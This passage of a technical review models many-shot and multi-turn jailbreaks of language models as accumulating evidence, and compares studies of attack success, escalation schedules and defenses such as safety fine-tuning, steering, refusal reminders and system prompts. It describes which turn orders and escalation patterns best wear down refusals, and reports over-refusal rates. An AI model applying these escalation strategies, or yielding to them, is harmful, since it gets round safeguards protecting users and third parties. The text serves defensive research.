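The constant in front is γ. The derivation comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to learning during training, with N as the number of updates. Bigelow and colleagues extended it to examples in a prompt. The discount is therefore an empirical correction that Bayes' rule does not require. If α is zero, the discount disappears and the drift is constant again.

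The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all trained to follow instructions. Bigelow and colleagues took five sets of 1,000 questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. A prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that fit the trait or belief, followed by a new question. The fitting answer was yes for half of the questions and no for the rest, so a model could not score well by repeating one word.

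The team read the probability of the fitting answer directly from the model's output. For every combination of 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, they averaged it over 100 random prompts. This gave 725 averages for each model and personality, to which they fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α. They then checked how well the formula predicted averages they had held out of the fit:

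| Model | Correlation with held-out averages | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The crossover point is the number of examples at which the unwanted behavior becomes more likely than not. The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personalities after only a few examples. It was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news, and 0.87 for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

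These are strong results for a formula with four parameters, but they don't test every part of it equally. In each round, the team held out two or three neighboring steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the others. The correlations therefore don't show that a fit to the first 20 examples would predict the results at 100. Many of the averages lay on a long plateau near 100%, where prediction is easy. The formula also holds only for moderate steering, since very strong steering pushed the answers toward an even split between yes and no.

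### Calculating the crossover

At the crossover, the log-odds are zero:

a·m + b + γN^(1−α) = 0

Moving the first two terms to the other side and dividing by γ gives:

N^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)/γ

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This requires a·m + b to be negative. Otherwise the unwanted behavior is at least as likely as the alternative before the first example.

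Suppose that α is 0.5, b is −4, γ is 0.5 and there is no steering. Then −b/γ is 8 and the exponent is 2, so N* is 64. The next table shows what happens with a lower prior or weaker examples, and compares the results with those for constant drift:

| Case | b | γ | N* if α = 0.5 | N* if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 0.5 | 64 | 8 |
| Lower prior | −6 | 0.5 | 144 | 12 |
| Weaker examples | −4 | 0.25 | 256 | 16 |

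Halving the strength of the examples doubles the crossover point under constant drift, but quadruples it when α is 0.5. Lowering b from −4 to −6 multiplies it by 1.5 under constant drift and by 2.25 when α is 0.5. Each defense delays the crossover more when returns diminish, because the extra evidence has to come from later, weaker examples.

Predictions are also sensitive to the exponent α. In the original case, the crossover point is 32 if α is 0.4 and 181 if α is 0.6. A modest error in α can shift the crossover point more than halving the strength of every example would.

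### Drift that falls as the prompt grows

In the original case, the first example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the 64th adds about 0.03 and the 256th adds about 0.016. The basic diffusion model assumes constant drift, so it does not fit this pattern if N is the measure of time. It does fit if time is measured as N^(1−α), because the log-odds then rise by a constant γ per unit of time. However, this adds the parameter α, which may differ between models and tasks.

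Leak makes the total level off, but under falling drift N^(1−α) keeps growing for any α below 1, so if γ is positive, a long enough prompt will always make the unwanted behavior more likely than not. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result with a similar implication, that if a language model updates in a Bayesian way, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behavior it is capable of. With at most 128 examples, slow growth can be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

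The formula also implies that each doubling of the number of examples adds more to the log-odds than the previous doubling. The deception figures for Claude 2.0 mostly show the reverse. The four doublings from 8 to 128 examples add about 1.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6, although the last step, from 128 to 205, adds 0.9 in less than a doubling. Pooling easy and hard requests could explain the mismatch, and the figure at eight examples is based on only a handful of harmful replies. One-word answers about personality may also follow a different curve from full replies to harmful requests.

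Even where the formula fits, it doesn't identify the process that produces the curve. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) used almost the same formula for a task with no harmful content. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks through two networks of words, a grid and a ring, and measured how often the model's next word was a valid neighbor. As the share of text from the ring increased, the crossover for the grid came later, as expected if evidence for the grid builds up only from the grid's part of the text.

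But a language model can also do well on this task by finding an earlier use of the current word and copying what followed it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues altered the model's internal activations and concluded that copying and inference about the network probably work together. The same may be true of many-shot jailbreaks, where a model could both copy the form of earlier answers and infer what kind of assistant it should be.

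### When harmful examples add nothing

The effect of harmful text on a model's behavior can depend on how the text is presented. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it questions from a broad set, mostly on other subjects. When the advice appeared as the assistant's answers, 31% of replies were misaligned for finance and 32% for sports, compared with less than 1% for either topic when it appeared in documents.

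In a separate test, instructing the model to continue in the style of the financial documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect when Liu and colleagues replaced the reckless advice with safe advice of similar length. How much evidence an example provides therefore depends on both its content and whether the model treats it as behavior to continue. The same harmful text may produce high drift in one format and almost none in another, a difference that counting examples or tokens cannot capture.

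The effect also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it. Several smaller open-weight models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the gap between the two presentations of financial advice was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as refusals increased.

A total that only rises cannot explain that reversal. A Bayesian account could if it added the hypothesis that the prompt is an attack, which would become more plausible as harmful examples accumulate. Bigelow and colleagues' formula allows only two hypotheses, a limitation they acknowledge. Liu and colleagues measured whether bad behavior spreads to harmless questions, not whether the model complies with a harmful request, so their results don't directly contradict the power law for jailbreaks. But the results are a reason not to assume that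 the drift measured in 2023 models is still positive in newer ones.

### A graded readout, and no estimate of noise

In the belief dynamics model, the probability of the unwanted answer changes smoothly with the log odds, so it doesn't jump when the log odds cross zero. In the original case, the probability is 38% at 49 examples, 50% at 64 and 62% at 81. The sudden shifts that Bigelow and colleagues describe are the steep middle of an S-shaped curve.

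Many-shot experiments are also poorly suited to finding a bound. The researcher chooses how many examples to include, and the model has to answer at that point, much like the people in Ratcliff's experiments who had to respond at a signal. Each prompt produces one reply, so researchers can't count the turns to failure. They can estimate the starting point relative to even odds, and the drift from there, but they can't tell whether an unsafe reply would have settled the rest of a conversation.

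They also leave out noise, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 prompts. An average of 50% could mean that every prompt gave the unwanted answer a probability of 50%, which would support a graded readout. It could also mean that half the prompts gave it nearly 100% and the rest nearly 0%, which would look more like a bound that only some prompts had crossed, perhaps because their examples happened to be stronger.

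The probabilities for individual prompts could distinguish these cases. Bigelow and colleagues recorded these probabilities but fitted only the averages, and they note that the formula fits averages better than the raw data. Without an estimate of the variation between prompts, the diffusion model cannot predict how widely failures would spread around the average, or how often a conversation with negative drift would fail.

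## Starting point and bound: what training, system prompts and refusal thresholds change

Developers can make a language model less likely to produce an unsafe reply during a long conversation by starting it farther from such a reply (the starting point in the diffusion model), making each message count for less (the drift), or requiring more evidence before it complies (the bound). The starting point and the bound affect failure times only through the distance between them, so experiments can often separate a change in distance from a change in drift, but rarely a lower starting point from a higher bound.

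### Training against many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues used their power law to judge defenses against many-shot prompts. If the constant term K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C, the negative log-probability of a harmful reply after one example, sets the line's intercept, and α sets its slope.

Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. This was true of both the supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate good replies, and the reinforcement learning stage, which rewards replies that score well.

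Anil and colleagues then trained the model on the attack. In the supervised version, they trained it to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples and tested it on prompts of up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, many-shot prompts of up to ten examples replaced the usual harmlessness prompts, so the model lost reward whenever it continued the harmful pattern. Again the intercept rose and the slope stayed about the same.

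If training raises C but leaves the slope unchanged, a long enough prompt still succeeds, however high C is. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the jailbreak begins to work once the surprise falls to 1.5. It then needs (C/1.5)² examples, which is 16 if C is 6, 36 if C is 9 and 64 if C is 12. If the slope were zero, adding examples would not lower the surprise.

Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be enough for a model with a small context window. But they found that combining the many-shot prompt with another kind of jailbreak can lower the intercept again, which shortens the prompt an attacker needs. They think a lasting defense has to flatten the slope or raise K, the curve's lower limit, but they saw no significant change in K either.

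A higher intercept corresponds only approximately to a greater distance to the bound with the same drift. In the example above, 16 examples reduce the surprise from 6 to 1.5 if C is 6, and from 12 to 3 if C is 12. While a harmful reply is still improbable, a fall in surprise nearly equals the rise in its log-odds, so the same 16 examples add about 4.5 when C is 6 and 9 when C is 12. If only the starting point had changed, they would have added the same amount in both cases. On this reading, training increased both the distance and the evidence per example, and the attack took longer because it still had to reach the same final level.

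### Flattening the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result from Llama 3.1 8B, using two mitigations. The first was input sanitization. Chat models rely on special role tags that mark who is speaking, and a company that hosts a model can strip these tags from user input. An attacker then has to write imitation tags, which the model may be less likely to treat as real. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that contained at least eight harmful or insulting answers and ended in an appropriate reply, and half of these prompts used imitation tags. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to protect the model's normal abilities.

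Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts of up to 48 examples on three sets of harmful requests and one set designed to elicit insults. Sanitization flattened the slope somewhat overall, and fine-tuning flattened it further. After fine-tuning, the slope was close to zero or slightly positive on three of the four sets, so extra examples no longer made the bad reply more likely there. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still negative but about half as steep as with sanitization alone. Ackerman and Panickssery call the combination of sanitization and fine-tuning the most effective. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it mainly raised the model's level of surprise at the bad reply and did not consistently flatten the slope.

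The effect on actual replies was large. These are the shares that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated appropriate after the longest prompts:

| Test set | No mitigation | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

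A defense that stops a model from learning from bad examples might also stop it from learning from good ones. To check, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model up to 64 examples of a task that labels digits as odd or even, without instructions, so it had to infer the task from the examples. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. It scored 7.73 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, which was not significantly different from the original's 7.85. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

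The fine-tuned model did worse in ordinary long chats. When the same judge compared the two models' replies to real users' conversations, it preferred the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied training set would fix this.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the imitation tags in their training data. Without the tags, the model did not generalize beyond its training set. The difference between training and test lengths may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to ten examples and tested on prompts three times as long, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested on similar lengths. They could not test longer prompts because Llama's context window was 8,192 tokens in their setup. On the first set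 of harmful requests, where the slope was still negative, they project that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples.

The result for sanitization is weaker. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked partly because a small model could not interpret the unfamiliar tags. Anil and colleagues found that changing the speaker labels hardly affected the slope and even seemed to make the attack more effective.

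### Steering as a shift of the prior

Bigelow and colleagues derive the fixed effect of steering in the belief dynamics equation from the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, as a direction in the space of its activations. The log-odds of the concept rise linearly as the activations move along that direction, so steering them m steps adds m times a constant to the log-odds. This addition doesn't depend on the evidence, so in Bayes' rule it acts as a change to the prior.

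The direction is the model's average activations over answers that fit the persona minus its average activations over answers that don't. A defender would steer the model in the opposite direction. If this lowered the log-odds by 2, it would delay the crossover as much as the lower prior did in the earlier example.

Attributing a shift to the prior rather than the bound is partly a matter of convention. Lowering a model's log-odds of complying by 2 has the same effect on its behavior as raising the bound from 0 to 2, so the same data also fit a higher bound. The experiments do support the claim that moderate steering shifts the curve without changing how much evidence each example provides.

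The vector's effect should not build up from turn to turn either, because the model recomputes its activations from the text and the vector shifts them by the same amount each time. Steering could still affect later turns indirectly, since a refusal produced under steering becomes part of the text the model reads. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this because they measured single answers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering was roughly linear only for strengths between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilist personas. Very strong steering made the model split evenly between yes and no, even after a long run of examples, so a defender who kept increasing the strength would end up with an incoherent model instead of a more cautious one. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers of each model, and it had no clear effect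 in phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or that the method used to build the steering vector failed.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering against many-shot jailbreaks but abandoned the approach. Their vectors were meant to help the model distinguish its own text from the user's. At every layer and strength they tried, steering either failed to stop the jailbreak or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. This shows that a steering vector can have no useful range of strengths. It doesn't contradict the account of steering as a prior, because the vectors targeted the speaker's identity rather than refusal.

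### System prompts and the refusal criterion

A system prompt comes before the first user message, so it could plausibly change the starting point. To test this, a researcher has to determine whether the prompt made the model more reluctant in general or better at recognizing harm.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA come two numbers:

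d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Discriminability, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, measures bias, and a lower value means more refusals of both unsafe and safe requests.

Suppose that d′ is 2 and the model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, which gives a criterion of zero. Lowering the criterion to −0.5 raises refusals of unsafe requests to 93%, but it also raises refusals of safe ones (over-refusal) to 31%. If d′ rose to 3 instead, with the criterion still at zero, the model would refuse 93% of unsafe requests and only 7% of safe ones.

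The study found that system prompts change bias more than discriminability. Either a shift in starting point or a higher bound would produce this result. A change in drift could also produce bias, if a system prompt made every message a little less persuasive, whether or not it was harmful. Ratcliff and McKoon's volunteers, who knew that one answer was more often correct, showed bias in both starting point and drift. A shift in starting point matters less as a conversation grows longer, while a change in drift matters more, so a researcher would have to repeat the measurement at several turns to separate them.

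### The price of a stricter criterion

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measured both sides of this trade for several defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran seven kinds of multi-turn attack on 120 harmful requests, and also counted how often each defended model fully answered harmless prompts that sound sensitive. In the next table, d′ and c follow from these averages, with a resisted attack as a hit and anything less than a full answer to a harmless prompt as a false alarm:

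| Defense | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts fully answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Self-reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| X-Guard | 44.4% | 87.5% | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 78.8% | 1.12 | 0.24 |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% | 2.56 | 0.22 |

The self-reminder, adapted here to conversations, is a prompt that tells the model to behave responsibly. It greatly reduced successful attacks, but it reduced full answers to harmless prompts almost as much. The criterion fell steeply and discriminability did not improve, as one would expect from a model that has only become stricter. STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, shows much the same pattern. X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, two versions of the model fine-tuned on multi-turn attacks, combine a stricter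 criterion with somewhat better discrimination.

TRACE is the exception. Miah and colleagues trained the model to list signs of manipulation in the whole conversation, weigh an innocent reading against a hostile one, and then answer, answer with caution, or decline. During attacks, the model found at least one sign 4% of the time at the first turn and 85% of the time by the seventh, when it declined 76% of the time. In harmless conversations, the rate at which it found signs stayed near zero.

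In the diffusion model, this looks like a change in drift. Messages that used to push the language model toward compliance now add up as evidence for refusal. Some of the rise must come from attackers asking for more in later messages, so the rise alone does not measure the change in drift.

The d′ values are useful only for comparing the defenses with one another. The attacks in this experiment are conversations with many chances to succeed, while the harmless prompts are single messages. The table therefore doesn't show how often each defended model would refuse a harmless request late in a long chat.

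That gap also affects *THRD* (2026), which presents a defense that adds up risk over the turns of a conversation. It reports an over-refusal rate of 18.8% on Llama, with most false alarms caused by single words, such as "kill" in "kill the process", rather than by accumulated risk. But *THRD* also makes refusals persist after a high-risk request, and its over-refusal test uses single turns, so it doesn't measure the effect of this rule. A user who triggered the rule by mistake would face refusals for the rest of the chat.

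*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) measures how models respond over many turns to harmless requests that sound risky. It used 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, and people rated the replies. Full compliance fell from 70% to 56% in DeepSeek-R1 and from just under 40% to 27% in Qwen2-VL. According to the paper, each reply strays a little from the one the scenario expects, and these deviations accumulate because later turns build on them. A refusal criterion that rejects few harmless requests at the first turn may therefore reject many more at the twentieth. The experiment included no attacks, so the rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones cannot be compared within the same conversations.

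### Reminders depend on where they stand

If evidence simply added up with equal weights, a reminder would do the same good anywhere in a prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested this with a single added example, a harmful request followed by a refusal. They placed it at different points in a prompt with 32 harmful examples and gave the prompt to Llama 3.1 8B:

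| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | |
| Start | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Middle | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| End | 4.2% | −3.7 |

The small effect at the start is roughly what adding up the evidence would predict, since there is one refusal against 32 harmful examples. Anil and colleagues found a similarly small effect in Claude 2.0, where placing refusal examples before a prompt with 205 harmful ones reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, but the researchers did not test how much the warnings impaired harmless use.

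A refusal at the end of the prompt has too large an effect for the model to be adding up examples with equal weight. Chen and colleagues propose that examples in a prompt act like small training updates, and that a refusal produces an unusually strong one because safety training has concentrated refusals in a narrow region of the model's activations. This might explain why one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful examples, but not why the same refusal does so little at the start. Position may matter because recent text counts for more. A refusal at the end also comes after the user's real request, so it is the last thing the model processes before replying.

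A reminder at the end does more than lower the model's threshold for refusing, because that alone would have raised over-refusal more. With the added refusal, over-refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set of harmless prompts and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Fine-tuning the same model with a method called MUSE raised it to 28.0% and 17.0%. The self-reminder that Miah and colleagues tested caused far more over-refusal than the added refusal did, although it is also just added text, so the form and place of a reminder seem to matter more than its presence. Chen and colleagues used single harmless prompts, so it is unclear how inserting a refusal at every turn would affect a long, harmless chat.

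### Shortening the history

Deleting old turns removes the evidence they contributed but does not change the drift. If the context includes only the last ten turns, the total evidence levels off, much as it does with a leak.

Deleting earlier turns leaves some of their evidence in place, because those turns influenced the replies that remain. Deletion can also remove evidence for refusal, such as an early admission of harmful intent. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, less history made GPT-4o safer but made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant less likely to challenge the user's delusion. OpenAI's safety summaries might avoid this problem, but the improvement OpenAI reports also includes the effect of new training. Anil and colleagues consider a hard limit on length undesirable because it would also block useful work with long documents.

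*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) gives another reason to shorten a conversation's history. It reports that a long context weakens a model's safeguards even when everything in it except the request is harmless. Harmless text contains no examples of bad behavior, so it is hard to see what evidence it could add.

### A bound that moves

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MEEA* that repeated exposure to mild, related messages gradually lowers a model's threshold for answering riskier ones. On this view, the messages lower the bound, which is the total weight of reasons the model needs before it complies, without adding to that total.

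Current data cannot distinguish a steadily falling bound from a faster drift due to added evidence, since both produce the same failure times. The model's output probabilities don't help either, because they depend on the gap between the accumulated evidence and the bound, which closes in both cases.

The harmless text in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* does not settle whether the bound falls. It was related to the subject of the request, so a model could have taken it as evidence of an innocent purpose. Length may also dilute the model's evidence for refusing, such as a system prompt now thousands of tokens back, which would be a leak with no change in the bound.

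Other results count against a bound that falls in every conversation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a harmless warm-up question lowered compliance with the final request. It tested 60 requests with ten repetitions each and kept the final wording identical across conditions, so only the history differed. *Beyond Over-Refusal* found that 20 turns of harmless conversation led to more refusals of harmless requests. If exposure alone lowered the bound, compliance should have risen in the first study and refusals should have fallen in the second. However, one warm-up question is very little exposure, and the bound might fall only for the topic under discussion. To test these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the accumulated total inside the model separately from the model's reply.

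### Which defense changes which parameter

In this table, "distance" means the gap between starting point and bound where the evidence cannot show which of them moved.

| Defense | Parameter it is supposed to move | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety training | Distance | Anil and colleagues: higher intercept, same slope | Moderate; the evidence per example may change too |
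| Fine-tuning on many-shot prompts | Drift | Ackerman and Panickssery: slope near zero on three of four test sets; Anil and colleagues: only the intercept changed | Moderate up to 48 examples, low beyond |
| Stripping role tags | Drift | Ackerman and Panickssery: flatter slope in one small model; other label changes left the slope alone | Low |
| Steering | Starting point | Bigelow and colleagues: constant shift in log-odds at moderate strengths | High for questions about personality, low for jailbreaks |
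| System prompt | Starting point | *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*: mainly a change in bias | Moderate for bias, low for the starting point in particular |
| Stricter refusal criterion | Bound | Miah and colleagues: a self-reminder cut successful attacks and harmless answers together | High for the cost, low for the bound in particular |
| Training to reason about the whole conversation | Drift | Miah and colleagues: more refusals at later turns of attacks, almost no added over-refusal | Moderate |
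| Refusal example at the end of the prompt | Accumulated total | Chen and colleagues: 63.5% to 4.2%, but little effect at the start | High for the effect, low for the parameter |
| Shortening the history | Accumulated total | Indirect, and models differ in direction | Low |

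## Whether the order of turns matters

If every message adds a fixed amount of evidence, the order of the messages does not affect the model's final state. Messages worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 units add up to 10 in any order. A researcher can test this by changing only the order of the messages.

When messages' effects simply add up, their order doesn't change the final total, but it can still affect whether the total reaches the bound at which the model fails, provided that some messages push toward refusal. Suppose the bound is 5 and four messages add +3, +2, −1 and −4. In that order, the total reaches 5 at the second message and the model fails. In reverse order, the total never rises above zero and the model never fails, although the final total is zero in both cases.

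### Three reasons order could matter

If the total leaks over time, recent turns count more. For example, if 20% of the total disappears at each turn, the messages worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 leave a total of 8.2 in rising order and 6.6 in falling order. An attacker would therefore do best to send the strongest message last.

Drift could also depend on the model's current state, so that each concession makes the next one easier. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the foot-in-the-door effect. If the total simply grew by 20% at each turn before the new message was added, the falling order would end higher, at 14.6 against 12.2 for the rising order, because the largest contributions would have more turns to grow. Gradual escalation works better only if the model refuses requests that are too far ahead of its current state. If it only accepts requests no more than one step beyond the last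 one it accepted, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 takes it to level 4, while 4, 3, 2, 1 takes it only to level 1.

Finally, some messages have no fixed value. A request for more detail is harmless or harmful depending on what came before it. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that, in a harmless setting, shuffling the turns in 10,000 training dialogues mainly reduced consistency on dialogues whose later turns depend heavily on earlier ones. If jailbreaks depend on order in the same way, an estimate of drift for one sequence of messages may not apply to the same messages in another order.

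### Repetition against escalation

The most direct tests are in *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 45 multi-turn attack methods and runs its own experiments. One experiment tried three approaches with 100 harmful requests: asking once, repeating the request with minor rewording up to ten times, and starting with safe, related topics and working up to the request within ten turns. An attack succeeded if the judge, GPT-4o, rated at least one reply 4 or more out of 5 for harmfulness.

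| Model | Asked once | Repeated | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition raised the success rate 2 to 6 percentage points above that of a single request, and escalation raised it 39 to 62 points. Li and colleagues use this result to compare accumulation, meaning the amount of conversation regardless of its content, with organization. They conclude that organization has an effect beyond that of the volume of context.

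Ten turns of asking the same thing achieved very little, which counts against a pure length effect but not against an accumulation of weighted evidence. Repetition mostly fills the context window with refusals, which should make another refusal more likely, while escalation fills it with cooperative answers. A model that added up evidence for and against complying would therefore show the same gap. The conversations also match only in number of turns, and refusals tend to be shorter than answers.

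### The same severities in a different order

A second experiment by Li and colleagues changed the order more directly. The attacker asked questions from a set graded by severity before making each of 50 harmful requests. The questions rose steadily in severity, stayed at a low level, or came from the whole range in random order.

| Model | Rising | Low level repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
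| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Only the comparison between rising and random order isolates the effect of order, because repeating low-level questions also removes the severe ones. Rising severity never did worse than random order, and on Mistral the two did equally well. With 50 requests per cell, a gap of 10 or even 15 points could be chance, so the order effect is clear in only three of the seven models, Llama-3 and the two Vicunas.

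The strangest results come from the Vicuna models. Repeating low-level questions worked as well as escalating, probably because these models comply so early that later turns hardly matter. In a related test, Vicuna-7b had already complied with 98% of requests after the first step. Yet random order cut the attack's success rate on that model to 24%. If severe questions are simply stronger evidence for complying, a leak alone can't explain this, because the random sequences contained more severe questions than the low-level sequences did. More likely, a severe question near the start provoked a refusal, after which the attack no longer succeeded. That fits state-dependent drift, but it also fits plain addition with a bound, if severe questions push toward refusal.

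### Different routes to the same severity

Li and colleagues also compared seven four-step schedules. All of them began one level up and ended at the same severity, so the total increase was the same and only the levels in between differed. The table numbers the levels from zero and shows their sum for each schedule, along with the success rate at the fourth step.

| Severity at each step | Sum of levels | Llama-3 | Qwen2 | Average of seven models |
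|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 96% | 28% | 84% |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | 9 | 20% | 74% | 71% |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | 9 | 88% | 10% | 79% |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 11 | 54% | 100% | 84% |
| 1, 3, 3, 4 | 11 | 86% | 72% | 85% |
| 1, 3, 4, 4 | 12 | 86% | 84% | 80% |

The sum of a schedule's severity levels does not predict its success, as it would if the evidence in a message were proportional to its severity. On Llama-3, two schedules with a sum of 9 reached success rates of 20% and 88%. The schedules that reached 96% and 20% differ by a single level at the third step, and the less severe one reached 96%, the opposite of what a leak would cause.

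A rule against large jumps doesn't work either, because the 96% schedule ends with a jump of two levels. Li and colleagues suggest that staying mild and then jumping late avoids triggering the model's defenses too soon. That explanation is plausible for Llama-3, but the two schedules that end with a two-level jump were the worst on Qwen2. The even schedule had the best average, but no schedule was best for every model.

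Some of this variation must be noise. The even schedule looks like the same design as rising severity in the previous experiment, yet Llama-3 complied with 68% of requests in one and 82% in the other, and ChatGLM with 96% and 74%. Differences of around 20 points between schedules therefore mean little, but the gap between 20% and 96% is much too large to dismiss as noise.

Two other results are relevant to the diffusion model. On Llama-3, the schedule with 96% success took 130 exchanges in total, while the one with 20% success took 625, so the extra exchanges did not make up for a poor schedule. With the 20% schedule, success was also higher at the third step, at 44%, than at the fourth, so at least some requests got an unsafe reply and then a safe one. This can happen with a graded readout, but with an absorbing bound it can happen only if the more severe fourth step has its own, higher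 bound.

The models in the ordering and schedule experiments all date from 2023 or 2024. The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash, appears only in a comparison of attackers. An attacker that followed a fixed plan succeeded in 27% of cases, and one that reasoned about the conversation and changed its plan succeeded in 47%, both within seven turns. So adapting to replies still helps against a newer model, but there is no matching test of whether the order of turns still matters.

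### Which turns carry the effect

To measure each turn's contribution, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, removed one earlier exchange at a time from finished attacks, kept the attacker's last message, and had the target model reply again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the deletions made the final reply safe. In failed attacks, 5.9% of the deletions made a safe final reply unsafe, so a few exchanges had been preventing an unsafe reply.

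He and colleagues conclude that turns contribute unequally, but equal contributions could produce the same split between necessary and unnecessary turns. Removing any one turn brings a conversation's total below the bound if it was barely above, but not if it was far above. A mixture of these two kinds of conversation would make about half of all turns look necessary.

The 47.1% could also be too high or too low. Resampling the final reply can produce a safe one even when no turn is deleted, which makes turns look more necessary than they are. Deleting a turn also leaves in place the later messages and replies it influenced, which makes the turn look less necessary than it is.

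Timing seemed to matter too. Successful attacks usually opened with harmless messages and became harmful later, while failed ones often became harmful too early or stayed harmless too long. When gpt-oss-20b refused in the first two of five turns, the attack rarely succeeded afterward, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed after early refusals. This looks like state-dependent drift that differs between models, but a request that a model strongly resists would also produce both an early refusal and a later failure, even if the refusal didn't cause the failure.

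### Whether each concession eases the next

If concessions build on one another, a conversation that has already become risky should be closer to an unsafe reply. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tested this by measuring how well a risk score for the current turn predicts whether the attack succeeds at a later turn. It used AUC, the probability that the score ranks a turn from an attack that later succeeds above a turn from one that doesn't. The AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70 on one set of requests and about 0.5 on another, which is no better than guessing.

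This is weak support at best. The attack's rules may have hidden some of the effect, though, because the attack accepted a new turn only if the risk score exceeded the highest so far. A conversation that already had a very high score could almost never advance, even if the model had become more willing to comply.

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including Llama 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, by following a jailbreak attempt with a plain harmful question on another subject. On average, the models answered between 9% and 12% of the questions when they came second but not when they came first. However, the follow-up was asked whether or not the first attempt had worked, so the gain can't be attributed to an earlier concession. Each question also appeared as a follow-up about ten times on average, which gave the models more chances to answer it.

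### Whether old turns fade

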